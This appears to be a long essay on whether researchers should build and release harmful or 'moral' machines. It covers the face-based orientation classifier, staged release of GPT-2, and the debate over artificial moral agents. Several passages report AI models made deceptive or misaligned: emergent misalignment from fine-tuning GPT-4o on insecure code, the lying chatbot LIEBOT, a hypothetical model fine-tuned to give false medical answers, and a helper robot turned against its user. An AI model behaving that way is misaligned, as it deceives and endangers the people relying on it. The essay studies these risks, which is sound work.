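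In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation*, Wang and Kosinski used an existing face-recognition program for the difficult part, which was turning each photograph into a list of numbers. They then used a standard statistical method to find which numbers went with which orientation. The more than 35,000 photographs came from a dating site where people had stated whom they were looking for. The New Yorker reports that when the researchers showed the classifier one gay and one straight man, it correctly identified which was gay 81 per cent of the time. For women, the figure was 71 per cent. Human judges were right 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women. With five photographs of each person, the classifier reached 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women.

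These figures are easy to misread because they come from comparing one gay person with one straight person, and real populations aren't divided into such pairs. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note*, a defence they last updated in 2022, gives the example of 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. Of the ten men the classifier rates most likely to be gay, nine are gay, but of the top 100, only 47 are. A police force that arrested the top 100 would arrest more straight men than gay men, and all of them would be harmed.

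Kosinski and Wang say that the results disturbed them and that they spent a long time considering whether to publish. They decided to do so for several reasons:

- Companies and governments already use tools meant to reveal intimate traits from faces, and they hold billions of photographs.
- Gay people, whom some countries punish with death, deserve to know about the risk and to have a chance to protect themselves.
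- The study gave no advantage to anyone who wants to invade other people's privacy, because it used off-the-shelf tools, public data and well-known methods.

They also point to an earlier success. A 2013 paper by Kosinski showed that Facebook "Likes", then public by default, reveal personal traits. He says Facebook hid them within weeks. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the paper was the reason.

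The first and third reasons depend on each other. If the powerful already have such tools, publication gives their possible victims a lot of information without giving the powerful anything new. But Kosinski and Wang's evidence that they do consists largely of patents and press articles about companies that claim to read character from faces. A patent shows that somebody wants to sell such a tool, but not that it works. A government that had doubted it might find a peer-reviewed paper more convincing than a company's sales pitch.

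The authors' own concessions weaken the second reason. They admit that few people would be willing to cover their faces, that many grooming choices are unconscious, and that privacy laws won't stop hackers or foreign intelligence services. Ultimately, they hope societies will become more tolerant. That is worth hoping for, but a gay man in a country that might execute him can do little with the warning today.

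Some critics said the finding was unsound. Two American gay rights organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, criticised the sample for including only white people. They also attacked the characteristics in the model, which KQED reports they called "superficial". Kosinski and Wang answered that the groups had dismissed the results without properly assessing the science. *Is this research ethical?*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, raised the problem of selection. If gay men find boyish faces attractive, they will upload their most boyish photograph to a dating site, and the classifier would then have learnt how people advertise themselves.

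*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, an essay by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, looked for ordinary differences that might explain the result. The original researchers had suggested that gay men in their sample might have less facial hair because of hormones before birth. The essay's survey found that gay men in their forties have as much facial hair as straight men, which suggests the difference is a matter of fashion. According to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, the essay also showed that answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about how people present themselves can predict orientation almost as well as the software.

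Kosinski and Wang reasonably answer part of this by saying that software exposes a man just as much if it identifies him by his beard or glasses as by his jaw. They add that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of more than 70 per cent for men. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) reported a similar ability with other photographs, and Kosinski and Wang cite it in their favour. But if a few simple questions do nearly as well, the finding is less about artificial intelligence than about the number of photographs and cameras in the world, which is also the essay's conclusion.

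Another criticism would apply even if the classifier worked perfectly. *Facing Identity* (2024) places the study in the tradition of physiognomy, the old and discredited practice of reading character from faces, and argues that face recognition has strengthened the belief that criminality and sexuality are visible in the face. On this view, a warning that computers can identify gay people can do harm if people believe it. An official who hears this may buy a program that doesn't work and act on its guesses.

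Hagendorff, who counts the classifier among his examples of high-stakes research, asks whether the reputation a scientist gains from an intriguing paper is worth the risk that others will turn it into a weapon. The release was only partial. Kosinski and Wang published the paper and later anonymised data, but AlterNet (2017) reports that Kosinski declined a request from the *Guardian* to test the algorithm. Leuner kept all data about individuals private and did not name his sources. Both decisions made the work harder to check but protected people who had never agreed to be used as examples. Researchers can warn the public about a machine while keeping much of it secret, so the need for a warning is a poor argument for releasing everything.

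### Whether checking requires public weights

A critic could accept all four arguments and still ask why anyone needs the weights of a misbehaving model. The best evidence for this objection comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who confirmed both the main finding and the control without having GPT-4o's weights. They needed only published data, a published method and paid access to OpenAI's own service, through which they fine-tuned the model before questioning it.

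Defenders of openness can cite the same study in reply, because it also shows how much researchers cannot see when they use such a service. OpenAI returned only the finished model. Schreiber and Goldstein could not examine *checkpoints*, the copies saved at intervals during training, so they could not see when the misbehaviour began. They tried training on one small portion of the data after another instead, but gave up because the portions were always too small to show a change or too large to show when it began. Slowing the rate of learning removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment, and they could only estimate how much more they might have removed with checkpoints.

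Checkpoints from the open models gave the researchers their most useful result, that a model usually learns most of its coding task before it starts behaving badly. They also note that they could not test Anthropic's and Google's leading models because those companies offered no such fine-tuning service. An outsider who relies on a company's service can also lose it, as Bendel did when the services behind LIEBOT disappeared.

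This is a strong reply, but it supports publishing ordinary models more than misaligned ones. Schreiber and Goldstein, like the team in Zürich, downloaded well-behaved models and made the bad versions themselves. Anyone with the training data and enough computing power can do the same. (How much harm the finished weights would then add is a separate question.)

The remaining arguments for publishing the bad weights are that it saves money and lets different groups study exactly the same model. The second benefit may matter more than it seems, because researchers have several rival explanations of emergent misalignment, including a villainous character within the model, the intentions implied by the training data, and the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* observes that each explanation rests on its own combination of models, data and methods, so nobody can test one against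 another. A common set of model organisms would help researchers decide between them. A laboratory could also share such a set only with vetted researchers, but outsiders would then need permission before they could check anything.

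## The view that some machines should not be built at all

Bendel and the advocates of open publication disagree about who should have a machine, but both assume that building it is acceptable. Some philosophers object to building moral machines because nobody has given a good enough reason to do so, and to building the most dangerous immoral machines because people may be better off without the knowledge required.

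### The case against moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the main argument against moral machines in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building such machines, find none good enough, and conclude that the burden of proof lies with the builders. They don't try to prove that the machines would be bad. They object to robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety, without live human input. These are roughly Moor's explicit ethical agents, so the objection doesn't apply to the cockpit alarm.

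They speak of six reasons but actually discuss seven. Machine ethicists have claimed that:

- moral machines are inevitable
- they would prevent harm to humans
- robots are becoming too complex to control in any other way
- the public would trust them more
- they would refuse to help with wrongdoing
- they would reason better than humans
- building them would teach us about morality

The first, fifth and last of these bear most directly on whether anyone should build the machines.

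The paper's recommendations don't quite match. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins write that the best way to avoid confusing moral machines with safe ones is "to simply not do it", but they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, while academics continue to study the subject. Taken literally, their proposal would let a university build such a robot and keep it, which is close to what Bendel does with immoral machines.

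In 2019, Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist who contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, called the moratorium premature because commercial development hadn't started. The only explicit ethical agents at the time were a handful of laboratory prototypes. Companies now sell language models with safety training, and Bendel's group built Miss Tammy on one of them. People can argue about whether such a model is an explicit ethical agent, but a moratorium today would have to deal with products already on sale.

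### Are moral machines inevitable?

In the argument from inevitability, machine ethicists claim that robots will need moral reasoning because they are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies, where their actions can hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept the premise, and report that sales of professional service robots rose by 25 per cent in 2015. They reject the conclusion because a kettle can also hurt people, yet it doesn't need morals. Therapy dogs work with vulnerable people too, and their trainers make them safe and reliable without expecting them to reason about ethics.

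Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's main example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on Corti, but the operator makes the decision and carries the responsibility. They see no reason why anyone must ever hand that role to the machine.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the Poulsen paper, replies that Corti is the wrong example because it only gives advice. The problem arises when somebody automates a whole task that requires moral judgement from a human, such as running the emergency line. Society can then forbid the automation, allow it and ignore its moral side, or try to build some moral sensitivity into the machine. Fossa prefers the last option, at least for cars, and thinks it is naive to expect moral considerations alone to decide what gets automated.

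Defenders of moral machines favour the example of self-driving cars. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that must either carry on and kill several people or swerve and kill one. No human could take over in time, so they conclude that the car needs moral reasoning. Alejandro Rosas expects moral machines to become necessary eventually, but he thinks the programmers of such a car should simply follow the law and that the car needs to reason only about the facts. So even people who see a need for moral machines, now or eventually, disagree about whether a self-driving car should be one.

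Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit moral machines are not inevitable. Formosa and Ryan add that inevitability wouldn't be a reason to favour them, and would mean at most that opposing them is pointless. The argument that someone else will build the machine regardless has the same weakness. Susan and Michael Anderson make the more modest claim that autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are already on their way, so somebody has to work out how they should behave. The Corti example doesn't rebut this argument, though the Andersons would keep humans in charge wherever people disagree about the ethics.

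### Would they refuse to do wrong?

In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal again. A robot with morals might have refused, and some machine ethicists see this as a reason to build one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as wrong. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner and tries to escape by car when he becomes violent. The car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and stops the engine from starting. In another example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

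Erica Neely, a philosopher who also contributed to the Poulsen paper, calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines. Almost any object can be misused, and nobody insists that all objects be light in case someone drops one from a window. She thinks whether a robot should fetch the wine depends on what the robot is for. A robot that only extends its owner's reach, like a grabbing tool, should fetch it. A care robot should probably refuse if its owner has agreed to let it look after their health, unless the owner is dying and comfort matters more. Adam Poulsen would never put moral reasoning into a breathalyser, because its central purpose is safety.

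Formosa and Ryan point out that an ordinary breathalyser also strands the woman, and can't take her danger into account. They're right that leaving out moral reasoning doesn't make a machine neutral. But drivers know what the simple device will do, which is an advantage Formosa and Ryan don't consider. If the car could make exceptions for emergencies, drunk drivers would have a reason to fake them.

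### What building them can teach

The computer scientist James Gips hoped in 1994 that programming ethical systems would reveal the assumptions built into ethical theories, and that people would learn to behave better in the process. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. They cite moral psychology research finding that emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of a situation influence moral judgement. We would therefore learn little about human morality from a robot that runs on an ethical theory.

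That answers only part of what Gips said, because he also expected to learn about the theories themselves. The Andersons claim to have done so with MedEthEx, a program that advises on dilemmas in medical ethics. They say that by applying machine learning to experts' judgements, they found a principle that the experts had followed but nobody had ever stated. Formosa and Ryan cite this as progress, but concede that researchers might have got as far without trying to build a moral machine.

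Winfield builds such machines to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour. In his experiments, a guard robot tries to stop other robots, which stand in for people, from falling into a hole, and it can't always save them all. He says one lesson was that robots do not resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans. Critics replied that the robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan answer that a more capable robot would still sometimes have to choose whom to save.

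Winfield calls these experiments very simple and far from explaining human morality. He also doubts that using moral machines in the real world would be wise. In practice, he is therefore close to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who would let academics continue studying the subject but keep the products off the market. They disagree mostly about whether the research is worth doing.

### Which machine, and where?

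Formosa and Ryan think the debate is too general. They would ask what sort of moral machine is proposed, where it would work and what it would be for. A toaster, for example, only has to be safe, but a machine may need moral reasoning if its inaction could harm people, if it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or if safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Even then, it needs such reasoning only where leaving the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

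Robbins has since proposed another solution, which is to restrict the machine's surroundings. A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone, as a humanoid robot at a sink might. For self-driving cars, the box would be a zone with special road signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that human drivers, who may be more dangerous, would still be in charge everywhere else, and that a car could still break down in front of another inside the zone. These are good objections for cars, but they are weaker for the many machines that can work well in a box.

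Their approach is also useful for assessing machines in the laboratory, where some of the usual worries about moral machines do not apply. One worry is that people will lose their moral skills if machines make their moral decisions for them, but Formosa and Ryan note that a single research machine could hardly have that effect.

Some philosophers argue that it would be wrong to make a machine that could suffer, and withholding it from release would not prevent its suffering. Formosa and Ryan reply that babies can suffer too, which is a reason to look after them rather than not to have them. This comparison is not very reassuring, because parents can usually tell when a baby is in pain, while researchers might have no reliable way to tell whether their machine was. But Formosa and Ryan also point out that the worry applies only to conscious machines, and they see no sign that anyone will build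 one soon.

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that the billions moral machines might require could perhaps do more good in health care or education. Formosa and Ryan answer that nobody expects other research to prove that it is the best possible use of the money. This reply seems fair for a student project like GOODBOT, but less so for a programme that cost billions.

### Collective scientific ignorance

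Machine ethicists can answer some critics by finding a better reason to build moral machines, but not critics who think the knowledge itself is too dangerous. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2018), in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argues for "a degree of collective scientific ignorance", although people normally treat knowledge as good and ignorance as bad. Nuclear physics made cheap electricity possible, but it also made possible the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Miller concludes that scientists should restrict dangerous knowledge where they can, and perhaps in some cases not acquire it.

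According to *Ignorance* (Peels, 2017), quite a few philosophers of technology have also argued that societies should aim for ignorance about particular technologies, such as ways of making weapons of mass destruction.

Hagendorff uses Miller's phrase for research that nobody pursues. Miller uses it more broadly, since he wants ignorance "at least among members of the general population". The general population is still ignorant in his sense if only a few scientists know how to make a weapon. His idea therefore covers both withholding a machine and not building it, and someone who accepts it still has to choose between them.

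Miller also has a narrow view of which research is dangerous enough. He notes that almost anything can serve both good and bad purposes. Farmers use machetes, for example, and so did killers in the Rwandan genocide. He therefore prefers to reserve the term "dual use" for research whose harmful use would involve weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or would otherwise do harm on a very large scale. One of his examples is work that makes a deadly germ spread more easily between humans, and LIEBOT would fall far short of that level of danger.

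Miller also gives an example of dangerous research done for a good reason. Scientists might turn a germ into a spray because they know an enemy plans to use it that way and they want to prepare a defence. Miller expects that some research of this kind would also help people make and deliver biological weapons. Bendel gives a similar reason for building a machine that lies, arguing that people can't fight such machines without understanding them. Both reasons are equally sincere, but far more people could die if the work on the germ got out.

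### Narrow bans and general methods

Hagendorff doubts that Miller's idea can work for machine learning as a whole, because its methods have so many uses. Emergent misalignment, for example, can come from ordinary fine-tuning. Banning fine-tuning would stop much harmless work, and a ban limited to bad training data would have to cover even bad advice about car maintenance.

He thinks the only reasonable way to limit research is to restrict very specific applications, such as synthetic media, and he worries that even this undermines scientific freedom. Some of his other examples of sensitive applications, such as software designed to assist with torture or carry it out, make the case for a narrow ban look stronger. It is hard to think of a general scientific question that could be answered only by building such software.

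Such a ban could be narrow, as in the case of autonomous weapons. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for prohibiting weapons that leave humans "out of the loop", which nobody supervises once they are operating. He would accept, under strict conditions, some weapons that a human supervises and can stop. Much of the software could be the same in both kinds of weapon. The ban would apply to how people use it, so researchers could keep studying the methods. That avoids most of Hagendorff's objection, but it also leaves anyone willing to break the ban with much of what they would need.

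A narrow ban is harder to write for language models because the same ability that lets a model write a convincing story also lets it write a convincing lie. Preventing all lying machines would mean stopping people from building capable language models, which is the kind of general restriction Hagendorff rejects.

### Is not building safer than building and withholding?

Not building a machine is safer in one respect than building it and withholding it, since nobody can steal or release a machine that doesn't exist. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that ethicists pay too much attention to what researchers intended and too little to the harm that arises when research circulates and others repurpose it. This is a good reason not to rely on a laboratory's good intentions. But if the harm comes from circulation, the argument also supports keeping the machine in the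 laboratory, provided the laboratory can do that.

The case for not building is much stronger if researchers can learn the same things more safely. The easiest alternative is a thought experiment. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins didn't need to build a breathalyser or a robot waiter to show that it can be hard to say what a machine ought to do. In the Poulsen paper, Neely says that moral machines force people to face dilemmas they prefer to ignore, such as whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, but imagining the machine seems to be enough for that.

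A thought experiment is much less useful for predicting what a machine will do. Few people would have predicted emergent misalignment just by imagining the effects of training a model on insecure code.

Researchers can also run a simulation, or build a machine that can do only one small task. Winfield's guard robot was harmless because it could only keep others away from a hole, and he still learned something about dilemmas from it. LIEBOT could similarly have been limited to its small store of ready-made lies. That version would have been safer, but it would not have surprised its makers as the internet-connected one did.

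Small versions can also mislead researchers. A cautious laboratory that had repeated Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment only on small models might have concluded that there was nothing to worry about. It could have found the problem safely in those same models if it had happened to train them on reckless medical advice instead.

A machine that performs only a limited task can still be harmful. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use AlphaGo as an example of a machine whose unpredictable moves raise no moral problem, because it only plays Go. But the makers of Pluribus, which only plays poker, thought its code too risky to release.

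For most of the immoral machines that researchers have built so far, it would be sensible to start with the smallest version that might answer the research question and build a larger one only if it doesn't. Moving to a larger version wouldn't be safe if the first one that worked could kill large numbers of people. Researchers would then have to stop at the small version and accept that they might be wrong about what the larger one would do.

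## The view that access should be widened in stages, after review

A researcher can publish a small version of a machine first, watch what people do with it, and publish a larger one only if nothing serious goes wrong. People who favour this approach agree with advocates of openness that most research should be published in full. For the few machines that look dangerous, they want somebody to assess the likely harm before publication and then decide who gets which parts, and when.

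In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) set out the choices in detail for synthetic media, meaning audio, video, images and text that a machine has made or altered. They didn't argue for any one policy. They thought the choice between releasing and not releasing was polarising researchers, and that having more options might help.

### What makers can vary

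Researchers can choose what to release, from a paper without the risky details to a working program, and they can also weaken the program. For example, they could release a lying chatbot as a small model that tells clumsy lies.

Researchers can also choose when to release a model. Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first, and tell everyone else once the maker has had a chance to fix it. Ovadya and Whittlestone list several ways to delay the release of a model. Its makers can set a date in advance, reassess the risks every two months, say, or wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same thing. In a *staged release*, they publish increasingly powerful versions, either on a timetable or in response to events.

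Makers also have to decide who gets access. They can consider each request individually and attach conditions, or they can audit people or organisations once and then let them see everything up to a certain safety level. The idea of safety levels comes from biology, where a laboratory that handles Ebola has to meet far stricter rules than one that handles harmless microbes. Research groups that trust one another can also share a store of models.

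Finally, makers can build safeguards into whatever they release. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird made users speak particular phrases so that they couldn't feed it recordings of somebody else. LIEBOT's growing nose was also a safeguard. Ovadya and Whittlestone say none of these measures is perfect and recommend using several at once.

A determined criminal could get round most of these measures, so the case for using them depends on how misuse usually develops. Somebody with bad intentions has to realise that a new machine could help him, get it working, and then find it profitable enough to continue. Face2Face, a video method whose makers did not release the code, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone think this made harmful use vastly less likely. By contrast, websites that generate faces of people who don't exist let anyone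 get a photograph for a fake account that no reverse image search would trace to a real person. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet", because people rarely lose access to a technology once they have it. Makers therefore have the most influence early on, before anyone has made the machine easy to use.

They also admit some serious problems. Two harmless pieces of research can become dangerous when someone combines them. Progress can be so gradual that nobody can say where the dangerous part begins. Sometimes the goal itself is dangerous, since a program that talks convincingly can comfort people or manipulate them. And if most researchers agree to hold something back, a group that breaks the agreement gains an advantage.

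### Five questions about a chatbot that lies

Hagendorff suggests five criteria for deciding how dangerous a piece of machine learning would be if released publicly: the size of the harm, how soon it could happen, how easily people could get access, how much skill they would need, and how aware people are of the danger.

Suppose a university group has fine-tuned an open-weight model to give confident, false answers about medicines, in order to study why patients believe such answers.

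Hagendorff's scale of harm runs from minor harm to individuals up to deaths or damage to whole societies. One wrong dose could kill someone, and a popular website that ran the model could hurt thousands. LIEBOT's false claims about energy drinks and Basel would rank near the bottom.

Anyone who had the weights could put the lying model online the same day. If the group had only an idea for how to train it, the harm would come later.

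Hagendorff's table seems to have its labels for ease of access the wrong way round, because it puts commercially available technology under "low" and classified knowledge under "high". With the labels swapped, access to this machine is fairly easy even before the group publishes anything, since the original model is free to download and a patient criminal could write the false answers himself.

The skill needed depends most on what the group releases. Running finished weights takes little skill, while someone who had only the paper would need to know how to fine-tune a model.

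Harm is easier to stop when people notice it quickly. A confident false answer about a medicine is hard to notice because it looks like a true one, and a patient who relies on it may never learn why he got worse.

Hagendorff doesn't say how much each of the five criteria should count or set a threshold for release, so the group still has to use its judgement. A reasonable decision would be to publish the paper and the results, and to share the model's weights and the false answers only with researchers who ask for them. He also suggests asking whether anyone could trace the harm to its source and put it right. That is a reason to let outsiders question the model on the group's own computers, where the group could keep records, rather than send them a copy. LIEBOT could probably be released under the same criteria, at least if it kept the nose that signals its lies.

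All five criteria are about harm. Google's policy in 2019, which Ovadya and Whittlestone quote, was to also consider the benefits of sharing, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the danger. Benefits matter in the medicine case too, but most of the benefit comes from learning how patients are fooled, which readers can do from the paper.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

The best-known staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text, without the training data. According to Hagendorff, the company feared that the full model would make disinformation campaigns much cheaper and spambots for forums and social media easier to build. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the release as an attempt to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse,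 and let society get used to such models.

OpenAI then released the three larger versions over the next nine months. Its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text these versions produced.

| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

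Increasing the model's size from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the survey score by 0.65, but doubling the size again added only 0.19. OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the largest model. That is a sensible use of evidence, though the company could have run the same survey without releasing any of the models. A staged public release is needed only to find out how people outside the developer use a model.

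*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on its staged release of GPT-2, describes how the company monitored for misuse and worked with outside partners. One partner, a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but it was not evidence that any had done so.

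OpenAI reported in November that it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), but had found no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

Hagendorff doubts the monitoring because it concentrated on online communities where people discuss their plans openly. It could not detect private plans, and a spam gang that had found a profitable use for GPT-2 would have had no reason to announce it. It also could not detect future plans or the work of skilled, well-funded groups that operate unnoticed for long periods.

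Another problem with relying on the early stages is that misuse may become more likely as the output becomes more reliable and coherent, as OpenAI itself expected. If so, the fact that nobody misused a weak version is little evidence that nobody will misuse a strong one.

The company also used the delay to build a detector, which caught about 95 per cent of the text from the largest model. Even at that rate, most of the text it flagged could be human if machine-written text were rare. If 1 in 100 posts on a forum came from GPT-2, and the detector also correctly classified 95 per cent of the human posts, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones. OpenAI said that the detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone, but published it to help other researchers, accepting that this would also help people who wanted to evade it.

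*Release Strategies* describes students who independently replicated GPT-2. One replication was published and another was held back, so OpenAI's restraint persuaded at most some of them. By November, other groups had also released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still carried out the last stage as planned, partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

It's hard to say how well the demonstration went. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention but doubted that the fanfare was justified. His own institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, a model that writes fake news. Yet Hagendorff lists Grover's website among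 the places where anybody could already produce fake news on any subject. This suggests that a staged release achieves little if the public can use the model freely in the meantime.

In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the largest one, but neither did. GPT-2 shows that a company can carry out a staged release over nine months, but not whether OpenAI would have noticed evidence against further release or stopped because of it.

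### Pluribus, released in part

In the same year, Pluribus's developers published pseudocode for their poker program but not the complete version, and they announced no plan to release the rest later.

Hagendorff's criteria fit the decision to release only Pluribus's pseudocode quite well. Pluribus threatened people's money rather than their lives, so the harm was modest. But a finished program would have let someone with no skill start cheating immediately, while anyone with only the pseudocode would first have to write a strong poker program. The danger was also plausible, since Hagendorff expects people to use such programs to win money illegitimately in any online game that pays out.

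The process was much less thorough than OpenAI's. The two makers weighed the risks themselves and explained the result in a brief remark in their *Science* paper. Perhaps that is enough for poker, but it would be less reassuring for a machine that could kill people, because readers could not tell how carefully the makers had considered the risks.

### What the Partnership on AI recommended

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) tried to replace such one-off decisions with a routine. The Partnership brings together companies, universities and other organisations, and its staff had spent two years discussing GPT-2 and similar cases with researchers. The paper made six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

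Individual researchers should say in their papers what is new about the work, what it is for, what harm it might cause, and how much computing power it took. Readers can use the last figure to judge how expensive the work would be for a criminal to copy. Researchers should also regularly discuss possible harm with their colleagues.

Laboratory heads should review the risks early, while the team can still change the project. They should also praise people who point out dangers, since those people may fear losing money or a publication.

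Conferences and journals should expect authors to discuss the consequences of their work, and should set up a separate process for papers that seem dangerous. Under the proposal, ordinary reviewers ask only whether the authors have thought properly about the risks, and a panel with wider expertise decides what to do about them. The separation matters because authors would learn to leave out the dangers if describing them frankly could get a paper rejected.

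Besides accepting or rejecting the work, the panel could ask the authors to remove some details, release it in stages, or give the code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI wanted to keep these measures for rare cases and thought researchers should usually publish as widely as possible.

A panel of this kind can act only on the papers it receives. Hagendorff points out that companies do much of their research outside the academic system, and that anyone can post a paper on a preprint server, where nobody reviews it thoroughly. Two researchers asked mathematicians whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm, such as one that could break encryption. A typical answer was that they would post it immediately because they had a right to.

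Ambition also discourages delay, because a researcher who waits may lose the credit to someone who doesn't. To protect that credit, Partnership on AI suggests, on the web page for its project on publication, publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but once the paper comes out, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the author had written it by the date the hash was published. A hash doesn't give a young researcher a publication to show an employer, so the Partnership also proposes a log of papers that a journal has accepted but not yet published.

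### Restricted access after GPT-2

Later attempts showed that a stage can easily end early. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them 12 days later. Serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the leak left very little time for it.

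Limits on access last longer when the model stays on its owner's computers, provided the weights don't leak. Hagendorff describes a licensing arrangement in which authorised people send requests to a model kept in one secure place. The owner can limit how often they use it and forbid certain purposes. He expects this to reduce abuse but not end it.

Schreiber and Goldstein made their misaligned GPT-4o through a looser version of the arrangement, a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers rather than reserving for vetted researchers. The service restricted what customers could inspect more than what they could make, which is odd if the aim is to keep immoral machines out of the wrong hands. Hosting a model serves that aim only as far as the owner checks what people train it to do.

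### Does vetting favour insiders?

Vetting can easily favor people with the right connections. Ovadya and Whittlestone accept that restrictions may leave a few research groups with too much control over how the technology develops. They also report that in 2019 researchers often vetted people who asked for their models by hurriedly looking them up on Google. *Release Strategies* acknowledges that vetting is hard on a large scale, that partners may leak the model, and that the choice of partners may be unfair. Partnership on AI adds that a company could use safety as a pretext for protecting its commercial secrets.

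*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral third party, or "staged release board", rather than the maker, decide who gets early access. An auditor whose access depends on the company may hesitate to publish embarrassing results, and would have less to fear if the board controlled access. Ovadya and Whittlestone think that a shared vetting system could also make research more open, because organisations that now keep results to themselves would have a safe way to share them.

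A board would deal with favouritism better than with exclusion. It could treat a company's critics and friends alike, but it would still need evidence that an applicant was trustworthy, and a professor with a laboratory has more of that than a student working alone. Students programmed LIEBOT and replicated GPT-2, so a fair scheme would probably need a lower tier of access for people like them, perhaps a hosted model with strict limits, and somebody would have to pay for it.

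### Can reviewers foresee what people will do?

Few researchers have training in risk assessment, and the effects of new technology can be hard for anyone to predict. Partnership on AI imagines a laboratory that analyses its work carefully and withholds the dangerous parts, but a student rebuilds the whole system from the parts the laboratory thought safe. Partnership on AI also warns that review can create a false sense of security. People may take fewer precautions with a machine that has passed review than with one that nobody has checked.

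It answers that reviewers don't have to foresee everything. They should include people from several fields, return to the question as the work develops, and expect to improve with practice. Staged release is a stronger answer because it replaces some of the guessing with observation. But as GPT-2 showed, observers see mostly what happens in public, and they can't recall released weights if they see a problem.

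Emergent misalignment is a hard case for any reviewer. A careful panel that saw the insecure code used for training might have worried that the model would write unsafe software, but probably not that it would turn malicious on other subjects. The same panel could easily have assessed the chatbot that lies about medicines, because its likely misuse is obvious from the description.

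## Is a moral machine safer to release than an immoral one?

A review panel would probably ask fewer questions about a robot that helps people than about a chatbot that lies about medicines. That could be a mistake, because somebody might alter the robot after its release, or the robot might harm people while working as its makers intended.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how hard such an alteration is. Alan Winfield, the roboticist whose guard robot kept others away from a hole, worked with Dieter Vanderelst, a colleague at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. They programmed a robot to help a player win a game, then turned it against the player by changing one line of code.

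### A robot at a shell game

They begin with an imaginary swindler who hides a ball under a cup and takes bets on where it is. A woman plays against him with her robot, Walter, who has X-ray vision. Walter points to the right cup and stops her whenever she is about to choose the wrong one.

In the laboratory version, two Nao robots (humanoids 60 cm tall) shared an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The red robot represented the woman, and the blue one represented Walter. Two circles on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. At the start of each trial, only the blue robot received the right answer, and the red one set off towards one of the buttons.

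About once a second, the blue robot's software listed five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to the left button, walking to the right one, pointing to the left one or pointing to the right one. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It inferred where the red robot was going from the direction it was moving. For simplicity, it also assumed that the red robot would go wherever the blue one pointed and that both would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

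The software then scored each predicted outcome with this formula:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

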